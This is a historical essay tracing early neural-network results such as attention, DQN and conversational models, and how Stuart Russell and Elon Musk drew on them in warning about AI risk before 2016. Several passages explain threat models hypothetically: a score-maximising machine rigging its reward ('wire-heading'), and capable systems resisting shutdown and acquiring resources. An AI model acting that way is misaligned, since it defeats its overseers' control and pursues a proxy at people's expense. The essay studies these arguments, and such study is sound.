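Before writing each French word, the decoder uses a small network to compare its current memory with each source word's list of numbers and score that word's relevance. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the lists.

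Suppose the decoder is about to write "zone", and the scores for "European", "Economic" and "Area" are 1, 1 and 4. The weights are then about 0.045, 0.045 and 0.91, so the decoder receives mostly information about "Area". For the next word, the scores change and most of the weight moves to "Economic". These numbers are invented, but Bahdanau and his colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted the weights for this phrase. The training data did not mark which words corresponded. Because the weights vary smoothly with the scores, backpropagation could train the scoring along with the rest of the network.

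| Network | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, no unknown words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without attention | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, trained for longer | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

With attention, translation quality did not fall even on sentences of 50 words or more. The network without attention began one long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients correctly, but by the end it had translated "his status as a health care worker" as his state of health. The test without unknown words favored the networks, whose vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language, but it suggests that vocabulary was the main reason they performed worse than Moses.

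Dzmitry Bahdanau joined the laboratory as an intern. In an account published by Turing Post, he says the idea came partly from translation exercises at school, where his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. Cho remembers Bahdanau explaining the design on paper one morning, and says he could tell halfway through that it would work. Bahdanau had it running within three or four days. He called it RNNSearch, and Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the last drafts of the paper.

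Bahdanau's attention mechanism had precursors. Sutskever and his colleagues, writing the same month, credited Alex Graves with an earlier one and called Bahdanau's an elegant variant. Schmidhuber has since claimed priority for related work from the early 1990s. Turing Post found a real mathematical resemblance but no evidence that Schmidhuber's work had influenced Bahdanau.

### Captions and conversation

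A decoder can start from any list of numbers, including one that describes a picture. In November 2014, Oriol Vinyals and three other Google researchers replaced the encoder with a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. They removed its last layer, which outputs the category, and trained an LSTM to write captions from the output of the layer below. Google's announcement, *A picture is worth a thousand (coherent) words* (2014), included the generated caption "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top oven".

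On a standard set of 1,000 photographs, the captions scored 59 on a version of BLEU that counts only single words, compared with 25 for the best earlier system and about 69 for people. A caption could score well on this measure with the right words in the wrong order, but the improvement was still big. Vinyals and colleagues expected their lead over hand-engineered systems to grow with more training data, because good collections of captioned photographs were still much smaller than ImageNet.

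The photography site Imaging Resource, in *What's in a picture?* (2014), found the progress in captioning thrilling and looked forward to software that would caption a whole shoot automatically, though it thought there was some way to go. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) combined captioning with attention, so that the decoder could draw on different parts of the picture as it wrote. Google's team tied with Microsoft for first place in a 2015 captioning contest, according to a follow-up to *Show and Tell* by Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016).

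*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) treated the reply to a remark as its "translation". Vinyals and Quoc Le trained one network on chats with a computer helpdesk and another to predict the next line in 62 million sentences of film subtitles, without writing any rules of conversation.

The helpdesk network talked one user through a connection problem until it was solved. The network trained on film subtitles answered that the purpose of life was "to serve the greater good" and the purpose of living was "to live forever". After several questions about morality, it replied "i don't have ethics". It answered correctly that a cat can't fly and has four legs, but when asked how many legs a spider has, it replied "three, i think". It said it was a lawyer when asked about its job, and a doctor when asked what it did.

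Four judges compared the network with CleverBot, a popular chatbot, on 200 questions. At least three of them preferred the network's answer on 97 questions and CleverBot's on 60, but CleverBot was a weak opponent. For example, when asked whether the sky is blue or black, it answered "I am 200 years old."

Vinyals and Le wrote that they had trained the network on the wrong objective. People usually talk to exchange information or achieve something over a longer conversation, whereas the network learned only to predict the next line. This is a small, harmless example of the value alignment problem, in which a machine's training goal differs from what people want, but Vinyals and Le treated it as an engineering limitation.

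### From translation to language models

Bahdanau's system added attention to a recurrent network. In 2017, the Google paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, which drops the recurrent part and uses attention to connect the words of a text directly with one another. A recurrent network has to finish one word before starting the next, which Cho says makes it notoriously hard to scale up. In training, a transformer can process all the words of a passage at once, so it makes much better use of many processors.

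Most language models today are transformers, but they still generate text the way the 2014 decoder did. They assign a probability to every possible next word, choose one, and feed it back in to generate the word after it. They respond to a user's question instead of translating an English sentence.

Ten years later, in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024) called Google's paper the cornerstone of the encoder–decoder design and credited it with inspiring later work on attention. That simplifies the history a little, since Bahdanau's paper came out in the same month. ICLR (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, made Bahdanau's paper runner-up for its own award and called attention a foundation for transformers and large language models. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2025) honoured another early attention paper,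 from 2015. The organisers chose these three papers from among those published ten years earlier, so the dates of the awards don't show when researchers first recognised their importance.

Bahdanau's own account is better evidence. He told the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that he "did not have the foresight" to see attention as the core operation of a network. When the transformer paper appeared, Bahdanau told his labmates that recurrent networks were dead.

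Cho remembers one early sign of what the models could do. A colleague had built a demonstration that could fill in unknown words while translating. When Cho entered a sentence saying that "unknown Korea" was a friend of the United States, the program filled in "South", and when he changed "friend" to "enemy", it filled in "North". He took this as evidence that the network had learned about the world from its training texts. But he told this story in 2026, when it was well known that language models do this.

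In 2014 Sutskever made a much bolder claim, according to *The Future of AI* (2024), a summary of his NeurIPS award talk. He argued that a large network with ten layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. The 2014 paper supports this account with a similar argument. It says that if some setting of a large network's weights solves a task, "for example, because humans can solve the task very rapidly", then training with enough labelled examples will find that setting.

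This forecast was about large networks in general, not translation or attention in particular. Sutskever left Google at the end of 2015 to help found OpenAI. OpenAI's founding statement and the January 2015 open letter on AI both mention translation.

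## Which results did Stuart Russell cite?

Stuart Russell singled out only one neural-network result, DQN, in his main public statements before AlphaGo's March 2016 match. He cited it in a March 2015 interview, about a year and a half after he began warning other researchers about AI. He used it as a sign of how fast the field was moving and to explain why a machine that pursues only a score could be dangerous. Before that interview, he had said that progress was accelerating, but he often gave no examples, and those he gave were mostly products.

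### A question from 1994

Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, came out in late 1994. Its last section, "What If We Do Succeed?", took its question from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young scholar baffles a panel of literary theorists by asking what would follow if they were right. Russell and Norvig thought AI researchers would be just as baffled. They mentioned the futurists Edward Fredkin and Hans Moravec, who had suggested that humanity's survival might matter less once it had created a higher intelligence, and called this "something to think about, anyway."

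The passage did not rest on any recent result, and Russell (2017) admits in *Defining Intelligence* that it did not contain much of an argument. He says it was obvious in 1994 that smarter machines would raise a problem of control, but that he didn't have a good understanding of exactly why people would fail to solve it.

The textbook's third edition, published in 2010, included an answer. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a blog post that quotes the new passage, notes that the book devotes three and a half pages to the risk that success in AI might end the human race, and only a paragraph or two to each of the other risks. One danger the textbook describes is a badly chosen utility function, the formula a machine uses to score possible outcomes. If designers tell a machine to minimise human suffering, it gets its best score by leaving no people alive, because people find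 ways to suffer even in paradise. This danger, described in print two years before AlexNet, became the centre of Russell's case.

### Accelerating progress, with few examples

In August 2013 Russell introduced a panel at a leading AI conference. His slides, *The Future of AI* (unrelated to the summary of Sutskever's talk of the same name), say that "progress is accelerating", that an industrial and military race is under way, and that researchers may soon have a roadmap, but they don't name a result. He may have been thinking of AlexNet, which had won its contest the year before, but probably not of DQN, which DeepMind didn't announce until December. None of the four panellists was known mainly for neural networks. One was Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car.

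When Russell spoke to GiveWell in February 2014, he again said that progress had sped up but did not name a result. According to GiveWell's notes, he said that a company or researcher could gain billions of dollars from a marginal improvement in an algorithm. He expected a race like the one to build nuclear weapons, and thought regulation might struggle to keep up.

His first widely read warning was prompted by a film. *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose mind ends up in a supercomputer, opened in April 2014. Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, used it as the occasion for an article in the Huffington Post on 19 April, which The Independent ran on 1 May. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, list these "recent landmarks":

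- self-driving cars
- a computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*
- the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana

The article doesn't mention ImageNet, AlexNet, DeepMind or neural networks, although Google had bought DeepMind three months earlier. IBM's *Jeopardy!* program had won in 2011, before the deep-learning boom. The phone assistants are less clear-cut, because Android phones had used deep networks to recognise speech since 2012. But Hawking and his colleagues were writing for newspaper readers, who knew Siri but probably not AlexNet, so their list is better evidence of what they thought would persuade the public than of what had persuaded them. The article also has four authors, and we can't tell which of them chose the examples.

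The article calls these landmarks "merely symptoms" of an arms race driven by unprecedented investment and a maturing theory. Russell returned to investment more often than to any other evidence. He mentioned the industrial race in 2013 and the billions being invested in February 2014, and the open letter of January 2015 makes a similar point. He didn't cite Google's purchase of DeepMind either, though it would have fitted this argument well.

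On 14 November 2014, Russell replied to people who thought the worry was silly in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment for the discussion site Edge. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which Russell advised, summarised the comment in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). According to the summary, he wrote that research had been accelerating rapidly and that senior researchers were considerably more optimistic than they had been even a few years earlier. The second point is a claim about experts' opinions, again with no experiment behind it that a reader could look up.

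### Deep learning by name

Russell does name deep learning in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The slides list three "rapid advances": deep learning in speech, vision and reinforcement learning; universal probability languages; and long-term, hierarchically structured behaviour. The last two were not neural-network methods. A universal probability language lets a programmer write down almost any model of an uncertain situation, and the computer then works out what follows from the evidence. Hierarchically structured behaviour means planning in large steps, such as "catch a flight", and filling in the details later.

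The slides are undated, but they cite a magazine article from 2014 and don't mention AlphaGo, so they were probably written between the two. They cite a method, "deep learning in RL" (reinforcement learning), rather than a particular result. That method must have included DQN, which was by far the best-known example.

Russell also warned against reading too much into the pace of progress. He listed "It's right around the corner" as a misconception, along with the idea that machine intelligence rises with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He expected machines to improve in several narrow areas first and become general later. According to *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, he repeated the caution in Cambridge in May 2015 but also said that progress was accelerating.

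Russell drafted the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) and was the first to sign it. The letter is more guarded, reporting "remarkable successes" in six areas: speech recognition, image classification, autonomous vehicles, machine translation, legged locomotion and question answering. The institute announced it on 11 January 2015, though its website now shows an October date.

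By then, deep networks led in speech and image recognition and had just become competitive in translation, but they had contributed little to walking robots or to IBM's *Jeopardy!* program. The letter doesn't use the words "deep learning" or "neural network". It attributes the progress to shared theoretical frameworks, data and processing power, and says AI had benefited from adopting probability, decision theory and statistical learning. Russell had built his textbook around a similar view of AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the longer paper that accompanies the letter, repeats the same list.

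The wording was also meant to attract signatures. The letter mentions "pitfalls", not extinction, and describes research as progressing "steadily". *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), FLI's own announcement, changed this to "rapid progress". Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Sutskever and the three founders of DeepMind all signed, so the people behind AlexNet, DQN and neural translation were willing to endorse a call for safety research. Their signatures are not evidence that they helped write it. The journal record for *Letter to the Editor* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), the version printed in AI Magazine, lists DeepMind's founders as authors, but its ten listed authors are the first ten signatories.

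Other people credited deep learning more readily than Russell did. In early 2015 CSER's director asked "Why now?" in a post for CRASSH, a humanities research centre in Cambridge, and answered that deep learning and other statistical methods had restarted progress on problems that had barely moved for years, such as image and speech recognition. *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, a 2015 interview with Russell in *Science*, mentions "recent breakthroughs in machine learning" when introducing him. The phrase is the journal's, so it is better evidence of how editors explained the concern than of how Russell did.

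### DQN and the newborn baby

Russell discussed DQN with a reporter in San Antonio in March 2015, about a week after the *Nature* paper. Quanta Magazine published the interview in April as *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. The article describes a network that learned to play Atari games better than people "in a matter of hours", without any built-in knowledge of aliens, bullets, left or right. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," Russell said.

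Russell's comparison of DQN to a baby is his clearest contemporary citation. It is dated and names a specific result, and he made it while explaining why AI worried him. He was wrong to say "hours", because DQN needed 38 days of play, but a baby who could beat a professional at Breakout after 38 days would be nearly as alarming. A bigger weakness of the comparison is that a baby is one learner, while DeepMind trained a new network for each game.

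The interview explains self-driving cars and phone assistants differently from the *Transcendence* article a year earlier, in 2014, which had presented them as symptoms of an arms race. Quanta Magazine reports Russell as saying that AI had made major strides partly because of "neuro-inspired learning algorithms", and gives these products as examples of where companies were using them.

### DQN as a machine with a goal

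Russell spent more of the interview on DQN's goal than on its speed. DQN pursues a high score, which causes no trouble in Breakout because players want the same thing. In a kitchen or a hospital, somebody would have to write the scoring rule, and the machine would pursue whatever that rule rewarded.

Russell suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes behaviour and has to work out which reward would explain it, rather than looking for the behaviour that earns a given reward. His example was a household robot that watches its owner get out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then look happy. The robot should conclude that coffee is one of the things people value in the morning.

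One way to make this precise is with probabilities. Suppose the robot starts by thinking it equally likely that its owner mainly wants coffee or mainly wants quiet. Someone who wants coffee runs the grinder on 90% of mornings, and someone who wants quiet runs it on 10%. (These figures are invented.) After the robot has heard the grinder once, the probability of "coffee" is

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

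After a second noisy morning, it is 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%, without anyone having written "coffee is good" into the program.

The calculation works only if the robot has a decent model of how people act on their wishes. In his FLI slides, Russell acknowledges that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and that their values differ. A robot that treated every action as a deliberate choice would see someone hit the snooze button each morning and conclude that they wanted to be late for work. Russell is still optimistic in the slides, because there is a vast amount of evidence about what people do and how others react, and because manufacturers need to solve a version of the problem anyway, even for machines of modest intelligence.

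He illustrated that commercial need with a robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, so it cooks the cat. After one or two incidents like this, nobody would buy household robots, so companies have a strong reason to get values right. This is a good argument for optimism about early machines, and Russell thought so too, but he told Quanta Magazine that he didn't know whether values good enough for a household robot would also be good enough for a much more intelligent system.

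DQN also gave Russell a way to explain tampering. In principle, a machine built to maximize its score could open the console and change the part that produces the score, which is known as wire-heading. In training, DQN counted at most one point per decision and multiplied a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay. A rigged console that gave a point on every decision would therefore be worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, compared with about 3 for hitting a brick in the earlier Breakout example. If DQN had been able to rig the console and had stumbled on the trick, its learning rule would have pushed it to do nothing else.

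DQN couldn't do this, because it could only move a joystick inside the game. Russell thought it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN would never change its goal of raising the score, but harder to prove that a machine acting in the real world would never interfere with the mechanism that reports the score. A proof would be harder still for a machine that rewrites its own program. Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, and similar limits apply to many other questions about what programs do. If a machine could turn itself into any program, nobody could prove that every version would be safe. Russell hoped that real machines would rewrite themselves within narrower bounds, but said that researchers knew little about this yet.

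### What DQN could not do

Russell said "There are some games where DQN just doesn't get it," and explained that these games require planning. A person who sees a locked door thinks "I need to unlock that", and then that this means fetching the key. DQN had no high-level action like "unlock the door", only single joystick moves, so it had to find a long sequence of them by luck. Russell didn't name a game, but the description fits Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN scored zero.

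People handle this by planning at several levels. Russell estimated that a person performs about 20 trillion physical actions in a lifetime, and that coming to the conference to give his talk had taken 1.3 billion. That is about 8,000 actions a second, so he must have been counting tiny muscle movements. Instead of planning each movement, a traveller books a flight, intends to take a taxi at the other end, and doesn't think about the taxi again until the plane has landed.

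Russell called the origin of such high-level actions "one of the missing pieces right now", yet his FLI slides list hierarchical behaviour as a rapid advance. Both could be true if machines were getting better at using high-level actions that programmers supplied but still couldn't invent their own.

Russell then came closest to a forecast, saying that if researchers solved the problem, machine capabilities would take another big leap. He said there were "two or three problems like that", and if all of them were solved, he could see no obvious major obstacle before human-level AI. DQN's failures therefore mattered to his view of the future about as much as its successes, because they showed him which problems remained. But any one of those problems might take decades to solve, so their small number is weak evidence of when human-level AI might arrive.

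### Which parts of the argument needed new results

The Edge comment has the most compact version of Russell's argument, which AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes. The concern, he wrote, is not "spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. Together with the slides and the interview, it can be set out like this:

| Premise | Did it depend on recent progress? |
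| --- | --- |
| People may build machines that make much better decisions than they do | Partly: progress made it more believable and seem closer |
| Such a machine will pursue the objective its designers give it | No: the textbook had described AI this way since 1994 |
| The designers will probably leave out something people care about | No: human values are hard to write down for any machine |
| The machine will often push whatever they left out to an extreme | No: this is a fact about optimisation |
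| Nearly any objective gives it a reason to keep running and to acquire resources | No: this is reasoning about goals |
| A solution will take a long time, so work should start now | Partly: the sooner the machines might arrive, the more urgent it is |

Russell's least familiar premise is that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when the objective depends on only *k* of them, will often set the others to extreme values. Suppose a machine divides 100 litres of water between cooling a factory and supplying a village, and the factory's output is the square root of the litres it gets. With 50 litres the output is 7.1, and with 100 it is 10. If the objective counts only output, the best choice is 100 litres for the factory and none for the village. The last litre raises output by just 0.05, but the machine still gives it to the factory because the village's supply doesn't count in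 the objective. Russell wrote "often" and not "always" because the machine may well leave the village's supply alone if it doesn't compete with the objective.

The premise about survival and resources is easier to dispute. DQN maximised its score without resisting being switched off, but it couldn't perceive the switch or do anything about it. Russell limited the claim to "sufficiently capable" systems, so DQN neither supports nor refutes it. Within a game, DQN did learn to avoid losing lives, because a dead player scores no points. This is a small-scale example of self-preservation for the sake of a goal, but Russell didn't use it.

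Russell knew that the core of the argument was old. In *Defining Intelligence* he credits it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had seen a draughts program that Arthur Samuel wrote at the end of the 1950s. The program learned by playing against itself until it could beat Samuel. It prompted Wiener to warn in 1960, more than fifty years before DQN, that people who put a purpose into a machine had better be sure it was the purpose they really wanted.

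Recent progress therefore mattered mostly for timing, and Russell was reluctant to rely on it even for that. His favourite story came from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his time, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If breakthroughs can come that suddenly, slow progress is no reason to relax, and work can start without a result like DQN to justify it. According to CSER, Russell wrote that no proof that AI would end the world was needed, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility".

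The analogy has a weakness, which Russell acknowledged in 2017. Szilard needed a single idea, and even then five or six years passed before anyone demonstrated a chain reaction. AI needs several breakthroughs, so Russell didn't think it could go from "never" to "done" overnight. Visible progress is therefore more informative than the analogy suggests, because each problem researchers solve leaves fewer remaining.

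### What Russell said later

Russell's best-known account of how he came to worry about AI is in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he writes that "by 2013" he was convinced the issue was possibly the most important question facing humanity. A few pages later he writes that from around 2011 deep learning produced dramatic advances in speech recognition, object recognition and translation. He doesn't say in the chapter that these advances caused his concern, though the dates would be consistent with AlexNet having influenced him. The 2011 date is imprecise for translation, where the neural breakthrough came in 2014.

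Russell's book says he tried out his ideas "in public for the first time" in November 2013, before an audience of mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He told them that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last. But almost the same line is in his slides from the August 2013 conference. He may not have thought of a conference of AI researchers as "in public", and the error is harmless. Still, if he misremembered by three months when he first used the line, the book isn't reliable evidence of when each experiment affected him.

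He also became more critical of deep learning. In 2015 he had marvelled at DQN, a program that began with no knowledge. Two years later, in *Defining Intelligence*, he said that learning from a blank slate explains "possibly the first five minutes of a human's life", since after that people use what they already know. They can learn a new kind of object from one or two examples, while learning programs might need thousands or millions. These views are compatible, and they suggest that DQN astonished him without persuading him that deep learning was the way to general intelligence.

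Russell's view of investment also changed. In 2014 he had treated heavy investment as a reason to expect progress to continue. He later compared companies' rush into deep learning with the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists had dictated. Firms had invested in those systems for fear of being left behind, and many gave up almost overnight when the results disappointed.

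In a 2018 interview for Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence*, Russell described AI as a field that includes robotics, planning, language, knowledge and reasoning, with machine learning as one part of it. Deep learning is one kind of machine learning. His comments on AlphaGo also covered more than its networks. He pointed out that the program learned to control its own deliberations, so that it found good moves with less computation. Russell had worked since the 1980s on how a machine should decide what is worth thinking about.

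Russell says the idea he now treats as the core of his solution came to him on the Paris Metro, not from an experiment. He was on sabbatical and travelling to choir practice one winter evening in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that AI should serve the overall quality of human experience, including moments like that one. Since nobody can fully specify this, a machine should always remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from them. *AI and Uncertainty* bases its account of that evening partly on a 2022 conversation with him.

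The dated statements only partly bear this out. In February 2014 he told GiveWell that it was hard to see how anyone could give a machine acceptable values, and the only ready model he could offer was raising a child. By March 2015 he had moved on to inverse reinforcement learning, but he still spoke of machines getting an approximation of human values and of having to "build in these value functions". He did not mention permanent uncertainty. The undated FLI slides come closer. They describe a machine that starts from a broad range of guesses about what people want and explores cautiously because it might be wrong. The textbook changed only in its fourth edition, whose preface says that *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* no longer assumes that an AI system has a fixed objective and knows what it is.

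## Which results did Elon Musk cite?

Elon Musk cited no specific deep-learning result in any of his well-documented public warnings about AI before AlphaGo's March 2016 match. He cited books, the speed of progress and DeepMind, in which he had been an early investor. By most accounts he began to take the danger seriously in 2012, when DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis pointed out over lunch that AI could follow people to Mars, an argument that didn't depend on any working program.

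### Lunch at the rocket factory

Musk and Hassabis met in 2012 at a conference held by Peter Thiel's investment fund, which had put money into both their companies. Hassabis then toured the SpaceX factory, and over lunch there Musk explained that he wanted a colony on Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth, such as a world war or an asteroid strike. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't come too.

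Metz and colleagues report that Musk hadn't thought of that danger. In *The control key*, a 2023 article in TIME, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson writes that Musk was silent for almost a minute, then decided Hassabis might be right. Musk promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it.

Neither account gives the month of the lunch. AlexNet won its contest in the autumn of 2012, so the lunch probably came first. DeepMind announced its Atari results in December 2013, roughly a year or more after the lunch. Neither account mentions a demonstration. As an investor, Musk may well have seen the Atari program before the public did, but if so, nobody seems to have recorded when.

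Both accounts are recollections published in 2023, but a remark Musk made in June 2014 supports them. When a CNBC interviewer suggested escaping to Mars if AI went wrong, Musk answered, "The A.I. will chase us there pretty quickly," according to a transcript quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*. He made the same point at a conference that October. The length of the pause may have changed in the retelling, but Musk clearly remembered Hassabis's argument.

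### How Google came to own DeepMind

Musk may have helped Google find DeepMind. According to Isaacson, a few weeks after the lunch Musk described the company to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, at whose house he often stayed. According to a LessWrong *Book review*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), reports that Musk bragged to Page about his investment and that this may have prompted Google to buy the company.

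Page then saw a demonstration of DeepMind's program playing Atari games and wanted to get involved. In March 2014 he told the TED conference that the system had learned to play old 8-bit games with superhuman performance and without supervision, as The Verge Today's *Larry Page talks privacy, medical records and machines mastering 8-bit games* reports. Page, the optimist of the two friends, thus cited the Atari result four years before Musk's earliest known mention of it.

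Accounts of the sale differ on when it began. Metz and colleagues cite three sources who say that Google and Facebook were already pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012. Isaacson writes that Musk heard of Google's plan at the end of 2013. They could both be right if Google pursued DeepMind for a year. DeepMind needed money by late 2012 because Thiel, its first major backer, had stopped investing. Mallaby writes that Thiel stopped because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre description of AI in 2012.

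Musk tried to stop the sale. He and Luke Nosek, a partner in Thiel's fund, began putting together a rival bid. Musk told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", according to Isaacson's book, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*. Hassabis chose Google in January 2014, mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, according to the review of Mallaby's book. The review also says it was doubtful whether Musk could raise the money without Thiel, and notes that sources conflict on which buyer would have left DeepMind more independent.

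Facebook had offered more money. Metz and colleagues write that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would not accept the founders' two conditions, the ban on military use and the ethics board. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

Sources also disagree on the price. Metz and colleagues give $650 million. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) follows Isaacson in giving $500 million, while AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent free in Elon Musk's head* reports a range from $400 million to $650 million. Musk made a profit at any of these prices, but he was unhappy to lose his foothold, and Mallaby describes him as still bitter a year later.

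The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended and heard DeepMind's plans. This is the best-documented occasion on which DeepMind told Musk about its work, but he had already made most of his public warnings by then. Musk and Hoffman later backed OpenAI, the rival laboratory that Musk co-founded that December. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt they had used what they heard to "double-cross him".

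### What Musk named in public

Most articles about Musk's warnings repeat other articles, so Emerj, a website that covers AI for business readers, compiled a list of his statements from the original recordings and tweets. The compiler admits that the list is incomplete, but it includes all the famous remarks. The table combines this list with press reports from the time.

| Date | Occasion | Evidence or authority he named |
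| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2014 | CNBC interview | DeepMind and Vicarious, as companies he had invested in |
| August 2014 | Tweets | Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* |
| 6 October 2014 | Vanity Fair conference | The speed of progress |
| 24 October 2014 | MIT symposium | None |
| November 2014 | Deleted comment on Edge | "Groups like Deepmind", and speed |
| January 2015 | $10 million gift | The opinion of leading AI researchers |
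| January and February 2015 | Tweets | Articles on the blog Wait But Why |
| March 2015 | Boao Forum in China | A comparison with nuclear energy |
| September 2015 | CNN interview | The speed of progress |
| October 2015 | Talk at Stanford | Self-driving cars |

Musk said on CNBC that he owned shares in AI companies to "keep an eye on what's going on", not to make a return. He, Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had invested $40 million in Vicarious, a start-up that hoped to build an artificial brain, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*. When the interviewers asked what the danger was, Musk mentioned the film *Terminator*, and when they asked what anyone could do about it, he said he didn't know.

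Musk's point about *Terminator* was that the people in the film who built the AI hadn't expected the outcome, and he compared this to Monty Python's line that nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition. Some LessWrong readers disliked the reference because the film makes people imagine evil machines, but his point was closer to the usual argument about AI risk than they allowed. Another reader objected, more convincingly, that DeepMind was doing ordinary AI research, so money meant for watching the danger would also help create it.

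In August Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*. In a second tweet he hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence, but added that it was "increasingly probable" that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. The words "increasingly probable" suggest that something had changed his estimate. It might have been a result he had heard about, but *Superintelligence*, which he had just recommended, is the simpler explanation.

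His vocabulary in October fits that explanation. At the Vanity Fair conference he talked about "recursive self-improvement" and a machine whose "utility function" is bad for humanity (Geier, 2014, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*). Both are standard terms in the writing on superintelligence. His example was a program that improves itself until it concludes that the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of people. Emerj compares this to a thought experiment Bostrom published in 2003, in which a machine built to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth to make more of them. Musk used spam because it is a trivial goal, and the argument is meant to apply to any goal. Existing spam filters did learn from examples, but he wasn't claiming that they had become impressive.

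Musk's remarks at MIT got the most attention, though they contained the least evidence. He called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared its developers to a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. He also said he was inclined to favour national and international regulation, but few headlines mentioned this.

### "Direct exposure to groups like Deepmind"

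Musk came closest to citing a result in November 2014, in a comment that he hadn't meant to publish. It appeared on Edge, in the same discussion as Stuart Russell's "moonshine" piece, and soon disappeared. Readers saved the text, and the LessWrong post *Musk on AGI Timeframes* reproduces it. He wrote that progress in AI was "incredibly fast" and "close to exponential", and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast it was. He said he didn't mean narrow AI, which is built for one task.

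Some readers suspected a hoax, but Musk's spokespeople confirmed that he wrote it and said it was a private email to Edge's founder, John Brockman, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. This makes it better evidence of his beliefs than the speeches, because he wasn't writing for the public.

Musk named DeepMind in the comment but did not say what he had seen there. When someone on LessWrong asked, another reader suggested either DeepMind's continuing work on deep reinforcement learning, which included DQN, or the Neural Turing Machine, a network that learns to write to and read from a separate memory. Either is plausible. Musk had also heard the founders' hopes and fears first-hand, so "exposure" could equally mean conversations or demonstrations. His financial connection with DeepMind had ended ten months before the comment.

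Musk also gave no measure of "close to exponential", and a reader asked what he could be measuring. He could have cited the ImageNet contest, where the winning error fell by 29% in 2013 and by 43% in 2014. A quantity that falls by a steady percentage each year is changing exponentially. But sorting photographs is a good example of narrow AI, which Musk had explicitly excluded, and this may be why he showed so little interest in the best-known result of the period. DQN would have suited his argument better because it was a more general method.

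### Five years, ten at most

In the Edge comment, Musk also made his only dated forecast from these years. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten "at most". Those periods ended in November 2019 and November 2024. Read in the ordinary way, the forecast was wrong, because by then no superintelligence had escaped onto the internet and no general AI had caused a disaster on the scale he seemed to have in mind.

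A more generous reading is that he was predicting a risk of disaster, not a disaster itself. If he thought there was a one-in-ten chance of disaster by 2024, he should have expected that none would happen. But "at most" is an odd way to describe a one-in-ten chance. He gave no probability and didn't define "seriously dangerous", so nobody can score the forecast properly.

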